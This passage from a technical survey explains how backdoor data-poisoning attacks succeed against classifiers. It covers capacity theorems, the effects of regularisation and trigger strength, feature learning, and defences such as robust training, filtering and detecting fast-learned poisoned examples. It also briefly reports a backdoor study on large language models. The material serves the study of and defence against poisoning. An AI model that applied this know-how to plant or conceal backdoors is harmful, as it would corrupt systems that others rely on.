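The proof relies on $\mathcal{H}$ being able to memorise the triggered set, which means it contains a classifier that labels all triggered inputs $t$ and agrees with $h^*$ on natural inputs. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so the learner will also find a classifier with no errors, though perhaps a different one. By a standard result in learning theory, any member of $\mathcal{H}$ that fits this many random examples perfectly is also right on nearly all new examples from the same source. This result gives a high attack success rate when applied to the poisoned examples and high clean accuracy when applied to the clean ones. The required $m$ does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny when the training set is large. If the capacity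 is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

Theorem 10 is the converse. If $\mathcal{H}$ cannot memorise any triggered set, no attack meets the conditions. Suppose an attack did meet them, to any desired accuracy. If natural inputs fall into the triggered set with some probability $\mu$ above zero, the backdoored classifier gets nearly all of those inputs wrong, because it assigns them the label $t$ while their true label is unchanged by the trigger. Its error on natural inputs cannot drop much below $\mu$, which contradicts the assumed accuracy. If natural inputs never fall into the triggered set, $h^*$ gives that set one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other without losing clean accuracy. $\mathcal{H}$ can therefore memorise the set, which contradicts the theorem's condition.

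Because of the phrase "to any desired accuracy", this second theorem shows only that zero capacity rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged. It does not rule out one that lowers clean accuracy very slightly. For example, if one natural image in a thousand already belongs to the triggered set, that set is not irrelevant, and the capacity may be zero. A backdoor there would still lower clean accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the largest loss in Gu and colleagues' digit networks.

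### A linear classifier with unused directions

Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the data leave some directions unused. For example, suppose inputs have three coordinates, and the last two are always zero. The first coordinate lies between 1 and 3 in class +1 and between −3 and −1 in class −1. A classifier with weights $w = (1, 0, 0)$ and the score $w^\top x$ labels every input correctly.

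The attacker takes inputs from class −1, sets the second coordinate to 1 and labels them +1. The weights $(1, 6, 0)$ fit this poisoned training set. A clean input has the same score as before, because its second coordinate is zero. The trigger adds 6 to an input's score, so an input from class −1 that scored between −3 and −1 now scores between 3 and 5 and is assigned to class +1. The third coordinate can be used for another backdoor in the opposite direction. With weights $(1, 6, -6)$, setting the third coordinate to 1 makes the classifier assign every input of class +1 to class −1.

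Manoj and Blum prove more generally that if the data occupy $s$ of $d$ dimensions and the attacker may add any fixed vector to an input, the capacity is at least $d - s$, which is 2 in the example. Real images can have unused directions too, such as the corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digits.

If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, the attacker can use a random direction without knowing which directions are unused, because most of a random direction lies outside the space that the data occupy. With $s = 100$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of length about 0.1 inside that space. This component must be too short to change an input's true label, so the required $d$ also depends on how far the clean data lie from the boundary.

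### A case with no spare capacity

The capacity is zero if the data cover the whole space and the classifiers are rigid. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a disc and a straight line through the centre separates the classes, turning the line by one degree changes the labels in two thin wedges, which together contain 2/360, or about 0.56%, of natural inputs. Any other turn also changes some of their labels, so only the true line classifies natural inputs correctly with probability 1. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions, provided every small ball in the region has some chance of containing data.

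An imperfect attack on the disc can also plant a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Suppose the patch function moves every input from above the line to a point less than one degree above it, so that the true label stays the same. With 10,000 clean training examples, the two wedges contain about 56. If the attacker adds 100 of these patched inputs, labelled as lying below the line, the true line makes 100 training errors and the turned line only about 56. A learner that minimises training errors will therefore choose the turned line, which has the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.56 percentage points. This attack doesn't meet Manoj and Blum's conditions because no line fits all the training data, but it might still be good enough for an attacker.

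Full coverage alone does not make the capacity zero. In another of their examples, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a classifier may switch between the two labels a limited number of times over that range. If the true rule switches once and the learner allows nine switches, the capacity is at least four, because changing the label of one isolated point takes two of the eight extra switches. The spare capacity here comes from the flexibility of the classifiers, not from a gap in the data.

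### Detecting and filtering poisoned data

Manoj and Blum also use this framework to study a defender who has the training set. Their results rely on the robust loss, which is the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels after at least one permitted patch function is applied. Adversarial training tries to minimise this loss. They prove that a defender who can minimise it will either obtain a classifier on which no permitted trigger works well, or see a high robust loss and know that the data are corrupt.

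Clean and poisoned examples conflict when a classifier is trained to be robust. To be robust on a clean stop sign, the classifier must still label it "stop" after someone adds the trigger sticker. To fit the poisoned examples, it must label stop signs with the sticker "speed limit". No classifier has a low robust loss if many examples are poisoned. If only a few are, the classifier with the lowest robust loss is robust to the sticker, so the backdoor fails.

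The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The learner has to know which patch functions the attacker might use, so preparing for faint perturbations gives no guarantee against a bright sticker. The learner also needs enough clean examples and a robust loss with finite VC dimension, and must be able to minimise that loss, which may be computationally infeasible.

Manoj and Blum tried the method on MNIST digits with a faint "X" in the corner as the trigger. After ordinary training, the attack success rate was 100% at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. After adversarial training, it was at most 1% at poisoning rates up to 20%, and 5% at 30%. The robust loss on the training set rose from 9% without poison to 13% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 41% at 30%. On unperturbed training images, the adversarially trained networks disagreed with 7% of the labels at a poisoning rate of 5% and 33% at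 30%. These figures are roughly the poisoned share plus the usual 2% error, which suggests that the networks did not fit most of the poisoned examples. A rise in robust loss from 9% to 13% would be a weak warning for someone who doesn't know the normal value, but at that poisoning rate the trigger rarely worked after adversarial training.

Two further theorems connect filtering with robust generalisation. Filtering means removing enough poisoned examples for adversarial training on the rest to work. Robust generalisation means obtaining, by any method, a classifier that resists all permitted triggers on new inputs. If at most a third of the data are poisoned, a good filter leads directly to a robust classifier, since the learner can filter first and then train. The other direction requires that at most a sixth of the data are poisoned and that the learner has a robust training method that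 works with twice the actual poisoning rate. The learner can then build a filter from it:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier to check the other half, and delete every example whose label differs from the prediction.
4. Combine what is left.

This works because a robust classifier gives a poisoned image its true label, which differs from the attacker's label. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the robust classifiers are wrong on 2% of poisoned and clean examples alike, the procedure deletes about 980 poisoned and 180 clean examples. The poisoning rate then falls from 10% to about 0.2%.

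In this framework, any training method that succeeds also solves the problem of identifying poisoned examples, so a defender cannot avoid that problem by finding a better way to train. The two tasks are equivalent in how much data they need, but this equivalence extends to computing time only where the robust loss can be minimised efficiently, as it can for some linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum leave open how far their detection result applies to deep learning.

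### Regularisation and model complexity in experiments

Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which limits how much of a family's flexibility the learner uses. Manoj and Blum give a linear case in which this blocks a backdoor. Let $\gamma$ be the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean example, and let the trigger be no longer than $\gamma$. The learner must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, using a $w$ no longer than $1/\gamma$, which is just long enough for the clean data. The trigger must raise a poisoned input's score from −1 or less to at least 1, which is possible only if $w$ has a length of at least $2/\gamma$, twice the limit. The learner therefore cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, but setting the limit requires knowing $\gamma$ for the clean data in advance.

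Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured the effect of regularisation in practice. They trained classifiers to minimise

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta \, L(\text{poisoned data}) + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation and $\beta$ runs from 0, which ignores the poisoned data, to 1, which gives them full weight. A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's labels, falls as $\beta$ rises. The steeper the curve is at the start, the more readily the classifier learns the backdoor. The researchers can estimate this initial slope without retraining the classifier on poisoned data.

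Most of their experiments used linear classifiers and support vector machines with curved boundaries to separate two classes of images. These experiments used 1,500 training images per pair of classes and usually a poisoning rate of 10%. Weakly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor faster than strongly regularised ones. In some settings, clean accuracy was high and the attack mostly failed, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. When linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew, particularly at the trigger's location. One sentence in the paper places the safe settings for linear classifiers at low regularisation, but this conflicts with the paper's learning curves and conclusions.

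Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs from ten classes. The trigger was meant to make the network assign each image to the class after its true one in the list, so the network still had to recognise the original class.

| Network and training time | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 15% poisoned |
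|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| ResNet50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Larger networks and longer training increased attack success, as the capacity view would suggest, but they also increased clean accuracy, so the larger network may simply have learned both tasks better. A shortage of capacity is also unlikely to explain the low success rates at 5% poison, because the same ResNet18, trained for the same ten epochs, reached 88% with three times as much poison. Training time and the amount of poison affect what a network learns without changing what it could represent. The initial slope also did little to distinguish strong backdoors from weak ones in these networks. Its maximum is 1, and at the smallest step size it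 was above 0.995 in all eight cases, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

Later theoretical work shows that regularisation can raise the price of an attack without preventing it. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, studied linear classifiers trained on a single poisoned example of length $r$. If this example points in an unused direction, the classifier's weight $a$ in that direction minimises

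$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + C \max(0, 1 - ar),$$

where a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation. The clean data have no component in this direction, so only the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ holds the weight down. The poisoned example reaches the full score of 1 if $r$ is at least $1/\sqrt{C}$. At $C = 1$, a length of 1 is enough, and at $C = 0.01$, the attacker needs a length of 10. The poisoned and the clean classifier give identical scores to all clean inputs.

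This result adds to Theorem 9 because it concerns a common regularised training method and needs one poisoned example rather than a number that grows with the VC dimension. Peinemann and colleagues extended the attack to wide neural networks under further assumptions. In their experiments with linear classifiers and small networks, one example gave an attack success rate of 100%. But the trigger at test time may have to be much stronger than the poisoned example. On CIFAR-10 the trigger, as a vector, was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so the triggered inputs did not resemble ordinary photographs.

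### What capacity leaves undetermined

The capacity condition does little to distinguish vulnerable deep networks from safe ones. Networks that can fit random labels have a lot of spare capacity, so nearly all of them probably meet the condition. The number of poisoned examples in Theorem 9 is not a useful guide either, because it depends on the VC dimension, which is enormous for a large network, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 images.

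The theory also does not predict large margins, because its definitions involve only the labels that a classifier assigns, not its scores. In the three-coordinate example, the highest possible scores can change while the capacity stays the same. Any weight above 3 on the second coordinate creates the same backdoor. If that coordinate can range from 0 to 1 and the first from −3 to 3, the highest score in favour of class +1 is 6.1 with a weight of 3.1, and 303 with a weight of 300. The highest score in favour of class −1 is 3 in both cases. If the second coordinate can also go down to −1, the reverse of the trigger favours class −1 just as strongly, so the highest scores for the two classes are equal.

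Spare capacity also does not guarantee that a model will learn the backdoor in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a backdoored model is a classifier that recognises triggers, so to plant a backdoor through false labels, the model must learn the rule that defines the trigger. If no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from labelled examples, false labels cannot plant the backdoor, however large the model is. An attacker who edits the weights directly avoids this limit.

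Kaneko tested two rules for defining triggers on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights and checked the remainder after a division. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models under the easy rule told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs. Under the hard rule, their accuracy was 82% to 87% on the training examples but only 50% to 51% on new ones, no better than guessing. The models had enough capacity to memorise most of the poisoned examples, but this did not give the attacker a working backdoor.

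## The view that a trigger is a feature the network learns well

Some researchers conclude that a backdoored network has simply learned the trigger well, because a backdoor can work on unseen images and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The trigger predicts the target class very reliably in the poisoned training set, and training makes the network rely more on any feature that predicts the labels, including one an attacker added.

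### Why a trigger can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in the ImageNet image collection and kept the correct label "cat". Adding a hat to a photograph from another class then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat. The altered photographs were fairly realistic, and an unaltered collection could also happen to contain many cats in hats, so a detector that uses only the data has no basis for flagging the altered collection but not the other.

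Khaddaj and colleagues also give examples of natural triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Tao and colleagues treated such triggers as weaknesses of clean models, but Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without extra assumptions, the distinction between a backdoor trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial.

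This rules out a universal detector, but a fairly weak assumption may be enough in practice. For example, hundreds of photographs with an identical yellow square and wrong labels would be unlikely to appear by chance in unpoisoned data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that every existing defence relies on some assumption and fails when an attack violates it. Some assume that the trigger is small, which is not true of the hats. Others assume that poisoned images never help a network classify clean ones, but a well-designed clean-label attack can violate that assumption.

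### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $\bar{m}(k)$ be the average margin that networks give to the labels of images with this feature, when exactly $k$ training images have it and the image being tested is not among them. For a poisoned image, the label is the attacker's. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

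$$s(k) = \bar{m}(k+1) - \bar{m}(k)$$

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training set can noticeably improve a network's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weaker feature, because adding one more photograph that contains it changes very little.

In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so that the number of poisoned images varied from network to network. For each poisoned image, they averaged the margin over the networks that had not trained on it. This average rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training half, while the margins of clean images stayed flat.

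Because the networks had never seen these images, they must have learned something that the poisoned images share. The margins for clean images stayed flat, which also fits the fact that a backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. But the experiment measured margins on real photographs, not the maximum margins that MM-BD uses. Wang and colleagues would also expect repeating one pattern to raise the margin, so the plots alone are not enough to choose between the two accounts.

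The case for the assumption starts from the fact that an attacker needs the poisoned images to raise the margin for the target class on triggered inputs from low to high. If 500 images raise it from −5 to 5, the average gain is 0.02 per image, so the trigger's strength must be at least 0.02 at some point as the images are added. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the attacker's.

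This reasoning doesn't establish at what point the strength is high, or that natural features are weaker. The assumption compares strengths at a fixed point, which in most of the experiments was half of the images with the feature. In one attack with a poisoning rate of 5%, the margin had already stopped rising by that point, so the strength was close to zero even though the attack worked very well. A trigger that the network has fully learned can therefore count as a weak feature.

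To measure strength without training networks for every possible feature, Khaddaj and colleagues fitted a linear formula for each image that predicts its margin from which images are in the training set. A feature's strength is then roughly the average effect that images with the feature have on one another's margins, minus the average effect that other images have on those margins. Poisoned images should stand out as a group whose members raise one another's margins unusually strongly.

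They tested this on eight attacks, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. In seven of them, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the 5% attack described above, the figure was only 60.9%, but it rose to 99.3% when they trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half, because the margin was still rising at that size. A practical search without this knowledge reached between 74% and 96%. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from as little as 11% to between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks. It reduced clean accuracy by about two to three percentage points. The assumption thus describes these attacks well, provided that the defender measures strength before the margin levels off.

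### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that making a trigger more conspicuous in the training data can weaken the backdoor, although one might expect the opposite if a network learns a trigger like any other feature. In their setup, the attacker chooses the trigger's strength in the training data, but its strength at test time is fixed, as when a sticker on a real road sign can only be so large.

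The model has two classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs are normally distributed around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes inputs from class −1 that make up a share $\phi$ of the training set, adds $\alpha v$ to each and labels them +1. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $\alpha$ is its strength in training. The learner fits a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ by minimising the squared difference between each score and its label, plus a penalty on large weights.

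The classifier's reliance on the trigger is $v^\top\theta$, its weight in the trigger's direction. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and the number of examples and the number of input features are both large, this reliance is approximately

$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}.$$

The constants depend on the poison share and on two quantities $a$ and $b$, which measure how easily the classifier can use the directions $\mu$ and $v$:

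$$A = \phi b\,(1 + 2(1-\phi)a), \qquad B = 1 + a, \qquad C = \phi b\,(1 + (1-\phi)a)$$

In Flynn and colleagues' notation, $a$ is $\tau g_{\mu\mu}$ and $b$ is $\tau g_{vv}$. For small $\alpha$, the denominator is close to $B$, so reliance grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For large $\alpha$, the term $C\alpha^2$ dominates, so reliance falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Reliance peaks at $\alpha^2 = B/C$.

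If $a = b = 1$ and the poison share is 5%, then $A = 0.145$, $B = 2$ and $C = 0.0975$, so the peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{2/0.0975}$, or about 4.5. With a poison share of 2.5%, $C$ is about 0.049 and the peak is at about 6.4. Halving the poison share therefore makes the training trigger needed to reach the peak about 1.4 times as strong, and lowers the greatest possible reliance from 0.16 to 0.12.

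A poisoned training example has an average score of $\alpha h_v - h_\mu$, where $h_\mu$ is the classifier's weight along $\mu$, for which Flynn and colleagues give a similar formula. A test input from class −1 with a trigger of fixed strength 4 has an average score of $4h_v - h_\mu$. With 5% poison, the formulas give these values:

| Training trigger strength $\alpha$ | Reliance on the trigger | Average score of poisoned training examples | Average score of test inputs with a trigger of strength 4 |
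|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.20 |

A positive score means the classifier predicts the attacker's class. At $\alpha = 20$, the classifier gives the poisoned training examples scores close to the required 1, but the test trigger no longer works on the average input. With such a strong trigger, a small weight is enough to produce the required score, and the penalty on large weights keeps the weight small. Wang, Miller and Kesidis's slope argument involves the same trade-off, since a smaller trigger needs a steeper response.

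An easy fit to poisoned training data is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a backdoor is. A defender might expect a powerful attack after seeing very high margins on the poisoned training images, even though a weaker training trigger would have made the network more sensitive to the sticker used in the attack. With the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, reliance also peaks and then declines, as it does with the squared loss, at a rate of at most about $(\log \alpha)/\alpha$.

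Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. When the trigger is faint, a poisoned image is close to an ordinary image with the wrong label, and fitting it distorts the boundary between the classes. A strong trigger lets the classifier handle the poisoned examples separately. Flynn and colleagues show that the gain requires limited training data, because random error in the learned weights matters less as the useful weight along $\mu$ grows.

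They also found that, at a given strength, a trigger works best in the direction in which the data vary least. Manoj and Blum's unused directions are the extreme case, where the clean data do not vary at all and so nothing in them interferes with the trigger.

To test whether the theory also holds for deep networks, Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They poisoned the training data at a rate of 5%, using a 2-by-2-pixel patch in a corner as the trigger. They varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5. Strength is the length of the whole trigger vector, so a strength of 0.5 changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. In a separate test with other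 patterns, triggers along low-variance directions were the most effective. The theory's formulas do not apply directly to such a network, so the results match the theory only in the shape of the curves.

### How feature learning lowers the cost of an attack

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, ask how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker can poison only a small share of the data. They use the same strength in training and at test time, which removes the peak. Multiplying Flynn and colleagues' reliance by $\alpha$ gives $A\alpha^2/(B + C\alpha^2)$, which rises steadily and levels off. For an attacker who can show the full-strength trigger at test time, the only drawback of a stronger trigger is therefore that people may notice it.

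The answer depends on how the network learns. In lazy training, the network's internal representation stays almost fixed, and training only adjusts how the output combines it. In feature learning, the representation itself adapts to the data. Seddik and Seddik compare the two in a very small model with the score

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

where $u$ is the one direction to which the model can respond nonlinearly. The lazy version has $\beta = 0$ and is a plain linear classifier. In the feature-learning version, $u$ lines up with the trigger and training sets $\beta$. The data again form two bell-shaped clouds, and $\pi$ is the share of the source class that the attacker poisons.

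In the lazy model, poisoning gives the classifier a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha$ in the trigger's direction. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the trigger changes its score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. In the feature-learning model, poisoning creates a curvature $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term contributes another factor of $\alpha^2$, for a total effect proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the attack equally successful as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker has to keep these products constant:

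$$\alpha_{\text{lazy}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With 100 times less poison, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong in lazy training but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. The full formulas also give the attack success rate. Let $S$ be the distance from a class centre to the boundary and $T$ the size of a trigger with $\alpha = 1$, both in units of the natural variation in the data. When little of the data is poisoned and the trigger is strong, the rate is about

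$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1 + 2S^2}{S}\,r\right), \quad \text{with } r = \frac{\pi\alpha^2T^2}{\pi\alpha^2T^2 + 2} \ \text{ or } \ r = \frac{\pi\alpha^4T^4}{\pi\alpha^4T^4 + 4}$$

for lazy training and feature learning respectively, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $S = 1.5$, $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$, a success rate of 50% requires about 5.5% poison in lazy training and about 0.44% with feature learning. Both models can reach a success rate of at most about 98.5%, and both keep a clean accuracy of about 93%. Feature learning makes the attack cheaper without raising its ceiling.

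In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, $T$ is larger in directions where the data vary less. This is consistent with Flynn and colleagues' view that low-variance triggers are the most efficient, although Seddik and Seddik describe the opposite relationship in their text.

The feature-learning model assumes that $u$ matches the trigger perfectly. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with the rest of the model, its overlap with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. By their estimate, feature learning determines the cost once this overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is 32% at 1% poison, so partial learning is enough. The squared term also responds equally to a trigger and to its reverse, a symmetry there is no reason to expect in deep networks.

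For their tests on image data, Seddik and Seddik chose pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or ships and birds. They did not train the small model on the images themselves. They measured the average and the variation of each pair of classes and drew artificial data from bell-shaped distributions with the same statistics. The required trigger strengths followed the two predicted laws closely. With 1% poison and a trigger of strength 3, the results were:

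| Data | Attack success, lazy | Attack success, feature learning | Clean accuracy, lazy | Clean accuracy, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 14% | 30% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST statistics | 28% | 99% | 85% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) statistics | 10% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 statistics | 28% | 97% | 66% | 72% |

The theory predicts equal clean accuracy for the two models, but in the three image-based comparisons the feature-learning model was also better at the ordinary task, so some of the difference in attack success may have another cause. The synthetic comparison doesn't have this problem, and its gap in attack success is smaller. Seddik and Seddik also trained an ordinary neural network in both ways on synthetic data and on the three image datasets. With feature learning, the attack worked with a weaker trigger at every poison share they tried.

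They propose that their result explains why a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor language models. However, even under the less steep law, the trigger must be stronger as the poisoned share of the data falls.

### How quickly networks learn poisoned examples

A feature that predicts a label reliably should be quick to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10% and tracked the average training loss on poisoned and clean images. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs. In six, it was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were an attack that uses a faint wave pattern and two that manipulate the network's internal features. Networks generally learned an attack faster when it was more successful or when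 more images were poisoned.

This rule compares different attacks. It does not contradict Flynn and colleagues' finding that poisoned examples become easier to fit while a fixed test trigger becomes less effective. Li and colleagues did not separate training strength from test strength.

They used the difference in speed to train clean networks on poisoned data. Early in training, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), their method pushes the loss back up. Poisoned images tend to fall below the threshold anyway, because the network learns them quickly. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to get their labels wrong, while continuing ordinary training on the rest. Even when half of the data was poisoned, unlearning this 1% removed the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated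 Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences that refine this idea.

A low loss still does not prove that an image is poisoned. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) likewise reports that some clean images end up with about the same loss as poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups precisely. Most images with a low loss are poisoned, but the network fits the easiest clean images about as well, as one would expect if a trigger is just an unusually easy feature.

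Fast learning is evidence against the idea that the network stores poisoned images individually, because the network would have to fit each one separately. The repetition account is consistent with fast learning, since it also predicts that a network quickly learns a pattern that doesn't vary.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, tracked a backdoor as the network continued to learn its main task. With Gu and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had an attack success rate of 100% after ten epochs, when its clean accuracy was only 71%. After 100 epochs, clean accuracy was 94% and the attack success rate was still 100%.

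They explain this persistence by the directions in which the two tasks change the weights. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights after it has also learned the main task. To first order, the output for a triggered image $x_b$ is

$$f(x_b; \theta_c) \approx f(x_b; \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b; \theta_b)^\top(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

If the change in weights is at right angles to the gradient for the triggered image, the last term is zero and learning the main task leaves the backdoor intact. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for ten epochs and then only on clean data for another 100, and the attack success rate was still 100%.

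They measured orthogonality as the angle between the average gradients for a batch of triggered images and a batch of clean ones, and counted about 70° or more as orthogonal in a deep network. Linearity, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well a linear formula predicts the responses of the neurons most involved in the backdoor when their inputs change slightly.

| CIFAR-10 network after 100 epochs | Angle | Linearity |
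|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42° | 0.47 |
| Patch (Gu and colleagues' attack) | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blended pattern | 73° | 1.00 |
| Image warping | 65° | 0.82 |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 |

The composite attack uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger, and its angle was about the same as in the clean network. Artificial patterns were much easier to separate from the main task. The poisoning rate made little difference. With a patch, the angle was 78° at a rate of 1% and 80° at 50%. But when the attack applied to only one source class, so that the network had to recognise both the class and the patch, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°.

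These results support the view that triggers are learned features, but ones that overlap to different degrees with the features the network uses for its main task. Some triggers, such as artificial patches, are nearly independent of those features, while others are built from them. A defence that relies on separating the backdoor from the rest of what the network has learned should therefore work best on artificial patches, even if both kinds of trigger are equally effective.

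High linearity is also consistent with a simple internal signal that the trigger switches on. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region in the network's internal representation. The original trigger shifts an image into this region, but other patterns can too. On this view, the network has learned something broader than the attacker's exact pixels.

### Observations that would separate feature learning from overfitting

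The feature view and the overfitting view are hard to separate because a pattern that repeats exactly is also a very reliable feature. One way to distinguish them is to keep the poisoned images fixed and change the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did this with a small MNIST classifier in *Homeopathic Learning*. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no clean images of 0 to 4. When tested on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%, although the poisoned images now made up a much smaller share of the data.

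Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned images, the digit's shape and the patch always occur together, so the network can use either to predict the label 7. Suppose that the shape is a signal of size 3 with weight $p$, the patch is a signal of size 1 with weight $q$, and the label requires $3p + q = 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, so the patch contributes only a tenth of the score. Clean images with the same shapes but a different label force $3p$ to zero, so the patch has to contribute the whole score. Repetition alone cannot explain this change, because the patch appeared on the same 500 images in both cases. The patch's contribution grew because the patch provided more information about the label beyond what the shape provided.

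A backdoor can also work perfectly without extreme confidence on triggered images. Zhang and colleagues softened the labels of the poisoned images, so that networks were no longer trained to give the target class a probability near 1. With a patch trigger, average confidence in the target class fell from 99% to 68%, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at about 94%. If the other nine classes share the remaining 32% equally, a confidence of 68% corresponds to a margin of about 3, compared with the margins of 14 or more that *ADS-C* reports for typical images in a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the maximum margin over all inputs. If MM-BD were run on these networks and the target class still stood out, its large maximum margin could not be a by-product of overconfidence on the poisoned images.

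One could also use Khaddaj and colleagues' 100,000 networks to test directly for memorisation. The test would compare each poisoned image's margin in networks trained on it with its margin in networks not trained on it, holding the number of other poisoned images fixed. A large difference would mean that the networks had partly memorised the image, while a small difference would mean that they relied on the shared trigger.

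Another test would vary the strength of the training trigger, as Flynn and colleagues did, and record the maximum margin of the target class. As the training trigger gets stronger, this margin should peak and then fall along with the attack success rate at a fixed test strength if it reflects how much the network relies on a feature. It should keep rising if it reflects how easily the network fits the poisoned examples.

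The most direct comparison would be between a trigger and an equally uniform feature that really belongs to its class. Suppose two models of van differ only in a small badge, which looks the same in every photograph, and all the labels are correct. A classifier has to rely on the badge to tell the vans apart, just as a backdoored network has to rely on the patch. If the badge gave its class an outlying maximum margin, MM-BD would be detecting strong, uniform features in general, and the term "overfitting" would add little to the explanation. If only the planted trigger produced such a margin, the false labels themselves would have to contribute to it, perhaps because the network must suppress the source class's features to fit them.

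## Defending by limiting or reshaping margins

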